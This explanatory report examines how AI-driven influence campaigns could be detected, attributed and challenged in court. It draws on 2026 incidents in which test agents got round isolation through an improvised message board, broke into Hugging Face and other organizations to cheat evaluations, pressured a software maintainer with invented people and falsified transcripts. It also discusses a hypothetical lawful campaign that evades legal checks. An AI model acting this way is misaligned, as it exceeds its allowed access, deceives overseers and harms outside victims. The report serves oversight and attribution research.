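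The agents' notes on an improvised message board are the part of the 2026 incidents that most resembles a lawful influence campaign. Each note used ordinary access, but together the notes connected agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Staff had several chances to recognize this. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the message board again, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

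The agents overloaded the store on July 4, and responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

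*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and entered its systems between July 11 and July 13. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and to learn how OpenAI would score it.

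Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company could not identify whose system it was. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Two days later, an alert about other activity inside OpenAI prompted an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. The two companies identified the source only by comparing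 records.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to explain why an agent's acts are hard to attribute. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it, while the AI company sees only the account and its requests.

METR also found that one agent took on the job of coordinating the others and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed the work on, and of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received tasks that originated with this coordinator. The attack therefore had something like a chain of command, and investigators who followed the orders upward might find an agent at the top that no human had appointed.

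### Attacks the victims did not notice

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the real systems of outside organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

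The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

A developer's records can therefore reveal an attack months later even if the victim does not know it happened. But Anthropic knew what to look for. A public web address is suspicious in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, whereas a recommended data format is a normal part of a consultant's report.

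People outside the testing organization played a larger role in the British case. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, all between July 25 and July 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer could easily have mistaken the episode for the work of one dishonest programmer with several accounts.

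The agents in all these incidents broke rules while pursuing tasks that people had assigned to them. The broken rules gave investigators a starting point, such as a stolen credential or a piece of malicious code. Because people had assigned the tasks, each trail led to an organization that had set up a test and kept records of it. A lawful campaign by an AI with its own aim would give investigators no broken rule to start from and no such organization to find.

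### Blaming a convenient human or state

The attack that Hugging Face disclosed came from a developer's own test, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Hugging Face wisely named no suspect, but its disclosure shows how natural it is to imagine one. It considered whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a company's model or used an open-weight model without any, and both possibilities assume a malicious operator.

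Failing to find a sponsor doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose an AI acts alone in one of every 20 lawful influence campaigns, and investigators fail to find the sponsor in a third of the others. When they find nobody, the chance that an AI acted alone is only about 14%, or 1 / (1 + 19/3). They would usually be right to keep looking for a person, but that makes it tempting to blame an innocent person who fits the facts.

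The facts could also be consistent with state involvement. Smith and colleagues adapt researcher Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. At the lowest step, a government helps to stop an attack from its territory, but Healey still assigns it some responsibility for the insecure systems involved. Smith and colleagues question what this step would mean for influence campaigns in countries that protect free speech.

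One of the middle steps is "state-encouraged". Evidence for it can include officials repeating the campaign's message and that message matching the government's aims. If the software company in the invented campaign were foreign, a trade minister praising its product abroad might provide both kinds of evidence.

Expressions of confidence can make an attribution sound firmer than it is. In a comparison of several scales, Smith and colleagues equate "high confidence" with scores of 60 to 79 out of 100. If those scores are read as probabilities, there is still a 21% to 40% chance that the accused had nothing to do with the campaign. Mistakes can also spread when reports cite other people's attributions. Of the 59 reports on influence operations that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution and 26 cited someone else's.

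One experiment suggests that ordinary people will blame a human even when an AI chose to do the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked British and American participants about a fictional AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. The experiment varied who chose the goal and who chose the method, with just over 50 participants for each version. Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 (none) to 100.

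| Who chose the goal | Who chose the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 87 | 47 |
| User | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | 49 | 73 |

In the last version, the AI decided on its own to seek power and concluded that it needed money. Participants blamed the user as much as they blamed one who had asked the AI to make money. In other versions, participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm, which led them to give the user, but not the AI, a smaller causal role.

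The participants knew what each party had done. An investigator would know much less and might be under pressure to name someone, so the tendency could be stronger in practice. But it might be weaker for lawful acts, since hacking a bank is plainly wrong.

A mistaken attribution could have much worse consequences when the suspect is a state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND, a US research organization, ran four times in 2025 with different groups, which included current and former officials. Players took the roles of senior American officials after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first half, nobody told them who was responsible.

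The players wanted very different responses depending on the culprit:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

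Preparing to confront China would make it very hard to cooperate with China at the same time. So the players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised.

The exercise shows why attribution matters but gives little evidence about whether anyone could achieve it, because the organizers told the players in the second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A lawful influence campaign would create less pressure for an immediate response, and no-regret measures, such as open data formats, are available against it too.

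Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and accept a human sponsor's claim that an AI had acted alone. One company behind the agent-run campaigns of September 2026 said its model had chosen the topics.

### Tracing acts through a developer's logs

An AI company's logs are probably the best substitute for evidence of a sponsor, because they record which account made each request. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect those logs with acts in the outside world. An authorized body plants a marker, such as a made-up reference code, in something the agent will read, then asks the AI company to search a short period of its logs for the marker. Because an operator might rewrite incoming text to remove odd codes, the marker can instead be something the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

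Markers could in theory link the bids in the invented campaign. Suppose the buyers put a different code in each of the 60 tenders, and five bidders per tender use the same AI company's models to read the documents. A search for the codes would find 300 matches. If one account had handled all 60 of the campaign's bids, it would stand out. But if the model had worked through 60 different customers' accounts, the search results would not distinguish those customers from the other 240 bidders.

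Chocron and colleagues allow searches only for a legitimate reason, and 60 properly run tenders don't provide one. Their method also doesn't cover open-weight models that operators run themselves. They assume that the company is honest and that its links between sessions and accounts are intact.

Investigators may also need to check whether agents have tampered with the logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

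Even accurate logs can point to the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. Investigators who traced the account would have been led to the owner, who was the victim. Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents trigger one another's behavior, as they did on OpenAI's message board.

### Following payments and computing

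Smith and colleagues say in their update of the attribution framework that financial evidence is often the strongest kind, although researchers who rely on public sources can rarely get it. It would be weak evidence in the invented campaign, because public bodies pay the consultancies for work they really did and nobody pays for the campaign as a whole.

An AI that needed its own money might leave a clearer trail. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), there is no technical obstacle to setting up an AI that trades stocks without human approval, using bank accounts it controls. Banks normally want a legally responsible customer, so investigators might find a person's name on the account. But that person might have set up the AI years earlier for a harmless purpose and stopped supervising it.

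Agents can also find ways to avoid paying. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried several ways to get money for one, failed, and found a free email service instead.

Computing bills have similar limits as evidence. OpenAI's agents ran on computers OpenAI was already using for tests. A model that pursued its own aim while serving customers would use computing those customers had paid for. Bills would be more useful if an AI had rented servers to run copies of itself, because someone must have opened the account.

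### Identifying the model and testing it

If no person is behind a campaign, identifying the model responsible may be the most useful finding, because someone may then be able to stop it. On July 25, five days after making the connection with Hugging Face, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. Nobody could halt all use of an open-weight model that strangers had already downloaded.

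Investigators may struggle to identify a model by its characteristic habits of wording or working. In the only direct test among these incidents, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't tell which model the agents used. Ordinary prose may reveal more of a model's style than computer commands do, but the consultants and letter writers in the invented campaign could edit the text before signing it.

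Even a perfect fingerprint would be weak evidence about a single text. Suppose one model helps write 30% of all letters to public agencies and every letter in the campaign. Finding its fingerprint in a letter would raise the chance that the letter belongs to the campaign from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 750. If investigators had already linked 300 letters by other means and the same model had helped write all of them, chance would be a very poor explanation. They would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as an advocacy group recommending the model to its members.

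Asking the model about its motives wouldn't settle the matter. In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real organizations because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Further tests suggested Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers.

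A developer can rerun a model's decision under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human suspect. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the information they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model had stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. The original incident alone would have made that model look safer than it was.

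Investigators could use the same method on a suspected influence campaign. They could take the requests behind the consultants' reports, remove anything that favored the software, and run each one hundreds of times. If the model kept recommending data formats that suited the software, instructions from the model's customers could not be the reason. This would require the developer's cooperation, and a model that detected the test might behave differently. A preference for one product could also come from ordinary training data in which that product was popular, so the test could show that the model was the source of the pattern but not that it had an aim.

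## When courts treat lawful acts as one unlawful course of conduct

If a developer refused to rerun its model for investigators, a court might be able to order it to cooperate. Courts can make companies hand over logs, emails and contracts, and in a few areas of law they can find a set of acts unlawful even though each would be lawful alone. But they consider such a pattern only when somebody brings a case that names a defendant, describes a harm and identifies a rule the defendant broke.

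It's hard to see who could bring such a case about the invented campaign. A prosecutor would need a crime to charge. Taxpayers generally can't sue in US federal court just because an agency spends money unwisely. A consultancy that lost a bid could challenge the award, but the court would review only that contract, for which the buyer followed the proper procedure.

A rival software company probably has the best chance. It has lost sales, and US antitrust law lets anyone whose business suffers from a violation recover three times the damage. The rival would still have to show that somebody violated the law, and that the violation caused its losses.

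### Judging a plan as a whole

The best-known US authority for judging acts together is the Supreme Court's decision in *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962). Continental was a small firm trying to sell vanadium, a metal that hardens steel. It alleged that a few companies controlled over 99% of US sales of ferrovanadium, the form steelmakers buy, and had conspired to keep others out. Five of Continental's ventures had failed, and it blamed the conspiracy for a shortage of raw material.

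A jury found for the defendants, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It examined the ventures one at a time and found a different weakness in most of them. For two ventures, Continental hadn't asked the defendants for material close enough to the date the venture failed. For another, it hadn't tried every other supplier. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, objecting that the appeals court had treated the claims as five unrelated lawsuits, "wiping the slate clean after scrutiny of each".

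This is close to pooling, but it helps less against a lawful influence campaign than it seems to. The appeals court had already assumed that the defendants broke antitrust law under a common plan, and the dispute was over whether the plan had caused Continental's losses. In *City of Groton v. Connecticut Light & Power* (1981), a federal appeals court rejected the idea that several partly valid claims could add up to one complete violation. Courts will pool weak evidence that a plan existed but are much less willing to pool small amounts of wrongdoing.

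In its lawsuit, the rival would therefore first have to show that there was an unlawful plan. The software company may have known nothing about the campaign, and none of the 60 consultancies set out to exclude anyone. Supplying one agency might not amount to a monopoly in any market.

The English doctrine of "lawful means conspiracy" fits better, at least by name. Under it, people who combine to injure someone can be liable even if everything they did was lawful. In *Crofter Hand Woven Harris Tweed v Veitch* (1942), Scottish dockers had refused to handle yarn for certain cloth makers, which hurt the makers' business. The House of Lords found no liability, because the main purpose was to advance the interests of the dockers' union and its members. An AI that wanted influence over an agency could similarly argue that its main purpose was to advance its own interests, not to harm its rivals.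 The doctrine also requires at least two people to combine, and the consultants in the example have never agreed with each other to do anything.

### When similar conduct proves an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much evidence of an agreement a plaintiff must have at the start of a lawsuit. Customers had sued the regional telephone companies, which had all resisted new competitors in similar ways and stayed out of one another's territories. One company's chief executive had said that competing in another's territory might make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right".

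The court dismissed the case by seven votes to two. Each company had its own reasons for behaving as it did, so their similar behavior was consistent with a conspiracy but didn't suggest one. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible before the plaintiff can use discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. One reason for this requirement was the cost of discovery, which can be as much as 90% of the expense of a lawsuit.

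The messages that would show a link between the acts are in the defendants' files, but the plaintiff can't see those files without already having some evidence of the link.

Better statistics wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The 400 acts in the invented campaign have a pooled signal of 6 standard deviations, which all but rules out chance. But the phone companies didn't claim coincidence. They had independent reasons to act alike, and so would 60 consultancies that consulted the same AI model.

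Courts ask for "plus factors", meaning facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists three common ones: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy. A consultancy that recommends a popular data format to a satisfied client shows none of these.

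### Pricing software as the current test

Courts are now deciding how these rules apply when competitors take advice from the same software. The largest cases concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software drew on private data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The department also objected to built-in rules, called guardrails, that tended to push rents above competitive levels.

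The landlords argued that each had only bought a license, so they had no agreement with one another. A federal court in Tennessee disagreed in 2023, even though no landlord had to contact another. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, the court found it most persuasive that each landlord gave RealPage its private data "knowing that RealPage would require the same from its horizontal competitors".

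Settlements have since ended much of the litigation without a trial:

- The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025. The company can no longer use competitors' private data to generate a rent recommendation, except in narrow cases. It can train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years.
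- A judge approved that settlement in 2026. As WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* points out, RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.
- Landlords settled with renters for nearly $360 million, which a court approved on October 15, 2026. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* puts the number of landlords at 41 and reports that they deny breaking the law.

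The renters' case against RealPage itself continues, according to Realtid. The dismissal covers only the defendants that settled, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, treats the whole case as finished. Cases brought by New Jersey and the District of Columbia are also still open. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reports that a judge let most of New Jersey's case proceed because the state alleged that nearly all the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage. In the District of Columbia's case, a judge has canceled a March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The litigation has changed how the software works, but the settlements do not resolve whether the old version was illegal.

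Two appeals courts have reached opposite results about another program, from a company called Cendyn, that recommends hotel room prices. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and during the appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The court held that competitors may independently choose the same supplier, even if prices then rise.

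The Third Circuit case concerned casino hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege that the software combined the hotels' private data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted its recommendations 90% of the time, and that Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they overrode it. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more. Casinos would normally cut room prices to fill the building with gamblers, so keeping prices high appeared to go against the hotels' own interests. In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

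Lawyers disagree about how much the two decisions differ. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the difference to the facts the plaintiffs in each case alleged, while the other Mondaq article argues that the Third Circuit was also unusually suspicious of pricing algorithms. If other courts become as suspicious, plaintiffs could get access to documents with less evidence. California has already moved in this direction. Since January 2026, its antitrust law has not required complaints to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

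Antitrust lawyers describe this type of case as a wheel. The software company is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. The invented campaign has a hub and many spokes but no rim, because the consultants don't know about one another. Criminal law also requires a rim to treat the spokes as one conspiracy. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court overturned convictions for a single conspiracy because the defendants' only connection was that they had obtained fraudulent loans through the same broker.

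European law is somewhat more favorable to the plaintiff. In the *Eturas* case (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies used a shared booking system whose administrator sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. But this test also depends on knowledge, so the presumption would not apply to the consultants if the AI never told them about one another.

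The AI could still create a rim by accident. If it used one consultancy's confidential bid to help another win a contract, the case would begin to resemble the one against RealPage. A careful AI would avoid using confidential bids this way, and the invented campaign doesn't depend on them, since each firm bids honestly at a fair price.

### Baseless petitions and the protection of lobbying

The 300 articles, letters and consultation responses would be better protected than the contracts. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The railroads had paid a public relations firm to produce material that appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The Supreme Court found this unethical, but held that antitrust law does not forbid companies to seek favorable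 laws, even if they want to destroy a competitor.

*California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) created the main pattern-based exception to antitrust immunity for petitioning the government. Trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose their competitors' license applications whether or not they had good grounds. The court reasoned that one baseless claim might go unnoticed, but a series of them could show that the companies were abusing the process to shut competitors out.

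Later rulings narrowed this exception. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a single lawsuit loses its protection only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the real aim is to hurt a competitor through the process itself. Some appeals courts use a looser test for a series of lawsuits, asking whether they were filed without regard to their merits. In a 1994 Ninth Circuit case, trade unions had brought 29 legal actions against a company's project and won 15. The court found that record good enough to defeat the accusation.

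By that measure the campaign's texts are very safe, because they are all accurate and some presumably persuade the agency. An AI that flooded the agency with false objections to a rival's product would be easier to sue, even if it sent far fewer texts.

### Hiring patterns proved by statistics

Discrimination law goes furthest in accepting statistics as proof of a pattern. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government sued a trucking company that had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom only 13 were Black or Hispanic. The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's standard practice, but not why the company had turned down each applicant. The government also presented more than 40 individual accounts of discrimination, which the Supreme Court said "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life".

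The court set out the arithmetic in another case that year, *Castaneda v. Partida*, about the selection of grand jurors in a Texas county. The method compares the actual number with the number expected if group membership made no difference:

Standard deviations = (actual − expected) / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *n* is the number of people selected and *p* is the group's share of the pool. Suppose an employer hires 100 people, 40 of whom belong to a group that makes up 25% of qualified applicants. The expected number is 25 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.33, so the difference of 15 is about 3.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce 40 or more about once in 1,500 tries. The court in *Castaneda* suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance explained it.

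*Hazelwood School District v. United States*, also from 1977, shows how much the choice of comparison pool matters. Of the 405 teachers a district near St. Louis had hired, 15 were Black. The government compared this share with the share of Black teachers in the whole area, including St. Louis. The district wanted to exclude the city because St. Louis had its own program to recruit Black teachers.

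| Selection | Group's share of the pool | Actual number | Expected number | Difference, in deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Castaneda*: 870 people called for grand juries | 79.1% | 339 | 688 | 29 |
| *Hazelwood*: 405 teachers, city included | 15.4% | 15 | 62 | 6.5 |
| *Hazelwood*: 405 teachers, city excluded | 5.7% | 15 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Worked example: 100 hires | 25% | 40 | 25 | 3.5 |

The same 15 teachers could be strong evidence of discrimination or almost none, depending on the comparison used, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which comparison was right.

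The worked example could also describe the invented campaign. Suppose the agency recruits 100 people in a year and 40 already know the software, compared with 25% of qualified applicants. The gap is again 3.5 standard deviations, so the agency's hiring would look unusual. But if the right pool is people who have worked in similar agencies, and a third of them know the software, the gap shrinks to 1.4. Even at the original 25% rate, the gap would shrink if the campaign spread its 40 recruits across 30 public bodies that hired 3,000 people between them. If those recruits took places that ordinary applicants would have filled, the number of hires who know the software would be only about 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number.

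Even a large gap wouldn't prove a legal wrong. Discrimination law prohibits discrimination based on traits such as race, sex and age, and knowing a particular program isn't one of them. Statistics can rule out chance, but the employer can then offer another explanation, and an agency that uses the software would have a good reason to hire people who understand it.

In these cases too, the acts are already linked, because one employer made all the decisions. A newer case may link decisions across employers. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none, sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge let other older applicants seek to join. If this approach succeeds, a court could examine the decisions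 of hundreds of employers together because they used the same tool. That could expose an AI system that favored certain applicants, but only if the law covered the favored trait or its effect on a protected group.

### Rules written to add up small acts

Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance which acts to add together. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report sometimes make several smaller deposits. Splitting deposits for that purpose is a crime called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally and the person owes no tax on it.

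The leading case is *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), about a gambler who owed a casino $160,000. After learning that the casino would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid reporting. Congress changed the law within months, so prosecutors now only have to show that a person knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it.

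Securities law similarly treats investors who act together as one person, though it requires disclosure instead of forbidding the conduct. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed US company's voting shares must publicly report it. In *GAF Corp. v. Milstein* (1971), a federal appeals court held that family members who agreed to pool their existing shares to seek control had formed a group, even if they bought no more. The agreement can be informal, and plaintiffs can prove it with indirect evidence.

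Both rules work because the law specifies a quantity and a threshold. No law sets a threshold above which people who influence an agency's choice of software must report themselves as a group. Both rules also apply only when someone has a particular purpose or has agreed to act with others. A consultant who won two contracts on merit would not have evaded a report or agreed to act with anyone.

### What political access and persuasion prove

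US courts are especially reluctant to find wrongdoing in ordinary political contact. While governor of Virginia, Bob McDonnell accepted gifts and loans worth about $175,000 from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him, hosted an event and contacted other officials. A jury convicted McDonnell of corruption.

In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's convictions. Federal bribery law covers exchanging something of value for an "official act", which the court defined as a decision or action on a specific matter involving a formal exercise of government power. Arranging a meeting or hosting an event doesn't qualify by itself. The court worried that a broader rule would make officials afraid to help their constituents, who often give them donations or invite them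 to events.

Meetings can still be evidence that an official agreed to do something more, but the case sets a demanding standard for inferring corruption from a pattern of access. The prosecution failed even though McDonnell received a watch, a loan and other valuable benefits, whereas officials in the invented campaign receive only competent advice.

Constitutional protection for speech is a further obstacle. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets, so persuasion is not unlawful just because its author is hidden. Protection for speech also limits how far courts can treat a movement as a single wrongdoer. *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) concerned a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. Some supporters had used violence, and a state court had held the participants liable for all the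 merchants' losses. The Supreme Court reversed because the peaceful speeches and marches were protected, and people did not become liable just by belonging to a group with violent members.

Courts have not settled whether an AI's output counts as protected speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. RealPage has argued that its recommendations are speech in opposing a New York law that bans algorithmic pricing in the rental market. Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that the company asked a court to block the law.

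The campaign's texts might be protected even if the AI has no rights of its own, because real people put their names to them and readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The law violated the rights of the people who wanted to read the propaganda, even though the foreign governments that produced it had no obvious constitutional rights.

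Courts accept disclosure rules, such as foreign-agent laws, more readily than bans. But the authors and consultants don't know about the campaign, so they would have nothing to disclose.

### Whose intent counts when software acts

Most of these doctrines depend on what somebody knew or wanted. An AI may behave as if it has a purpose, but a court can't hold it liable because it isn't a legal person. For the same reason, a company that uses AI can't shift the blame to the software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

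That case was simple because the airline owed the customer a duty to be careful, and nobody had to prove intent. When intent matters, courts look for it in a person. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a trading platform malfunctioned. The platform argued that the trades were a mistake and that the other side should have known it. Singapore's highest court examined the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the other side's software, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He hadn't known that the trades would be a mistake, so the court let them stand.

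The reasoning suited programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. No programmer chose how a modern AI model would respond to each situation. If its developer was trying to build an honest assistant, a court that examined the staff's intent would find it good, even if the model was pursuing a very different aim.

A company can sometimes be liable based on knowledge that no single employee has. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a bank that failed to report withdrawals by a customer who repeatedly cashed several checks at once, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more. A federal appeals court let the jury treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's own. This is the closest the law comes to linking, because facts that seemed harmless to each employee could together show that the company knew.

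Other courts have been wary of going further. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts known to several employees. It is even less certain whether a court would treat information in an AI company's logs as something the company knew if no employee had read it. The logs might contain every request behind the 400 acts, but if stored information counted as knowledge, a company that kept millions of conversations would be treated as knowing almost everything its customers did with its AI.

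Some legal claims don't require proof of intent. A plaintiff could argue that the developer was negligent in testing its model, or that the model was a defective product. A 2025 California law also bars the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Courts have long experience with negligence that injures someone or damages property, but they often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. A rival's lost sales would be such a loss, and an agency's loss of independence would be hard to value.

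A plaintiff would have a better chance of proving knowledge if someone had warned the company. If researchers gave a developer good evidence that its model was steering public bodies toward one product, and managers did nothing, they could no longer claim ignorance. Courts can also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But the warning would have to come from someone who had already linked the acts, and the plaintiff would still need to identify a law that the continued campaign violated.

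## How fast institutions respond and how fast an AI could act

An institution may recognize an influence campaign and still be too late to stop it. Detection lag, the time from the start of a campaign until an institution recognizes it, is only part of the delay. Someone may then have to identify who is responsible, prove a case and make a remedy work. Judging by large competition cases, these later steps can take six years or more. The invented campaign lasts one year, and an AI could try to finish sooner.

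### How long each stage takes

No single case has a known date for every stage, so the table uses several cases. From the third stage onward, all the examples involve deception or alleged violations. An entirely lawful campaign would probably take longer to recognize, if anyone recognized it at all.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An act enters a record | US federal contract | 3 business days |
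| | US lobbying, April to June 2026 | 20 to 110 days |
| The record becomes public | US defense contract | 90 days after signing |
| Someone notices | Acutus, the AI-written news site | About 109 days |
| | Workplace fraud | 12 months (median) |
| | Price-fixing cartels | 5 to 7 years (average) |
| Someone links the acts | Acutus | About a week |
| Someone names the source | AI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 7 days after the break-in |
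| Someone proves a case | US case over Google's search engine | 3 years 9 months |
| | EU cartel investigations, 2017–2019 | 5.5 years (average) |
| A remedy takes effect | Google case, first remedies | 18 months after the ruling |
| | Google case, sharing data with rivals | Over 2 years, and still waiting |

The first two stages are fast because governments set deadlines for them. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.604 Responsibilities*, an official who awards a US contract must complete a report on it within three business days, or 30 days for some urgent purchases. According to DFARS PGI's *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*, the Defense Department then withholds its contract data from the public until 90 days after signing to reduce risks to military operations.

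Lobbying takes longer to appear in public records. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* gives lobbyists 45 days to register after they are hired or first contact an official, whichever comes first. They must then file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026) lists July 20 as the deadline for April through June 2026, so a meeting on April 1 could go unreported for 110 days.

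Lobbying reports list the client, the specific issues and the agencies involved, which is the information an investigator needs to link separate acts. But a firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter. The campaign's 300 texts would never appear in these reports, because their authors have no client.

### How long cartels last

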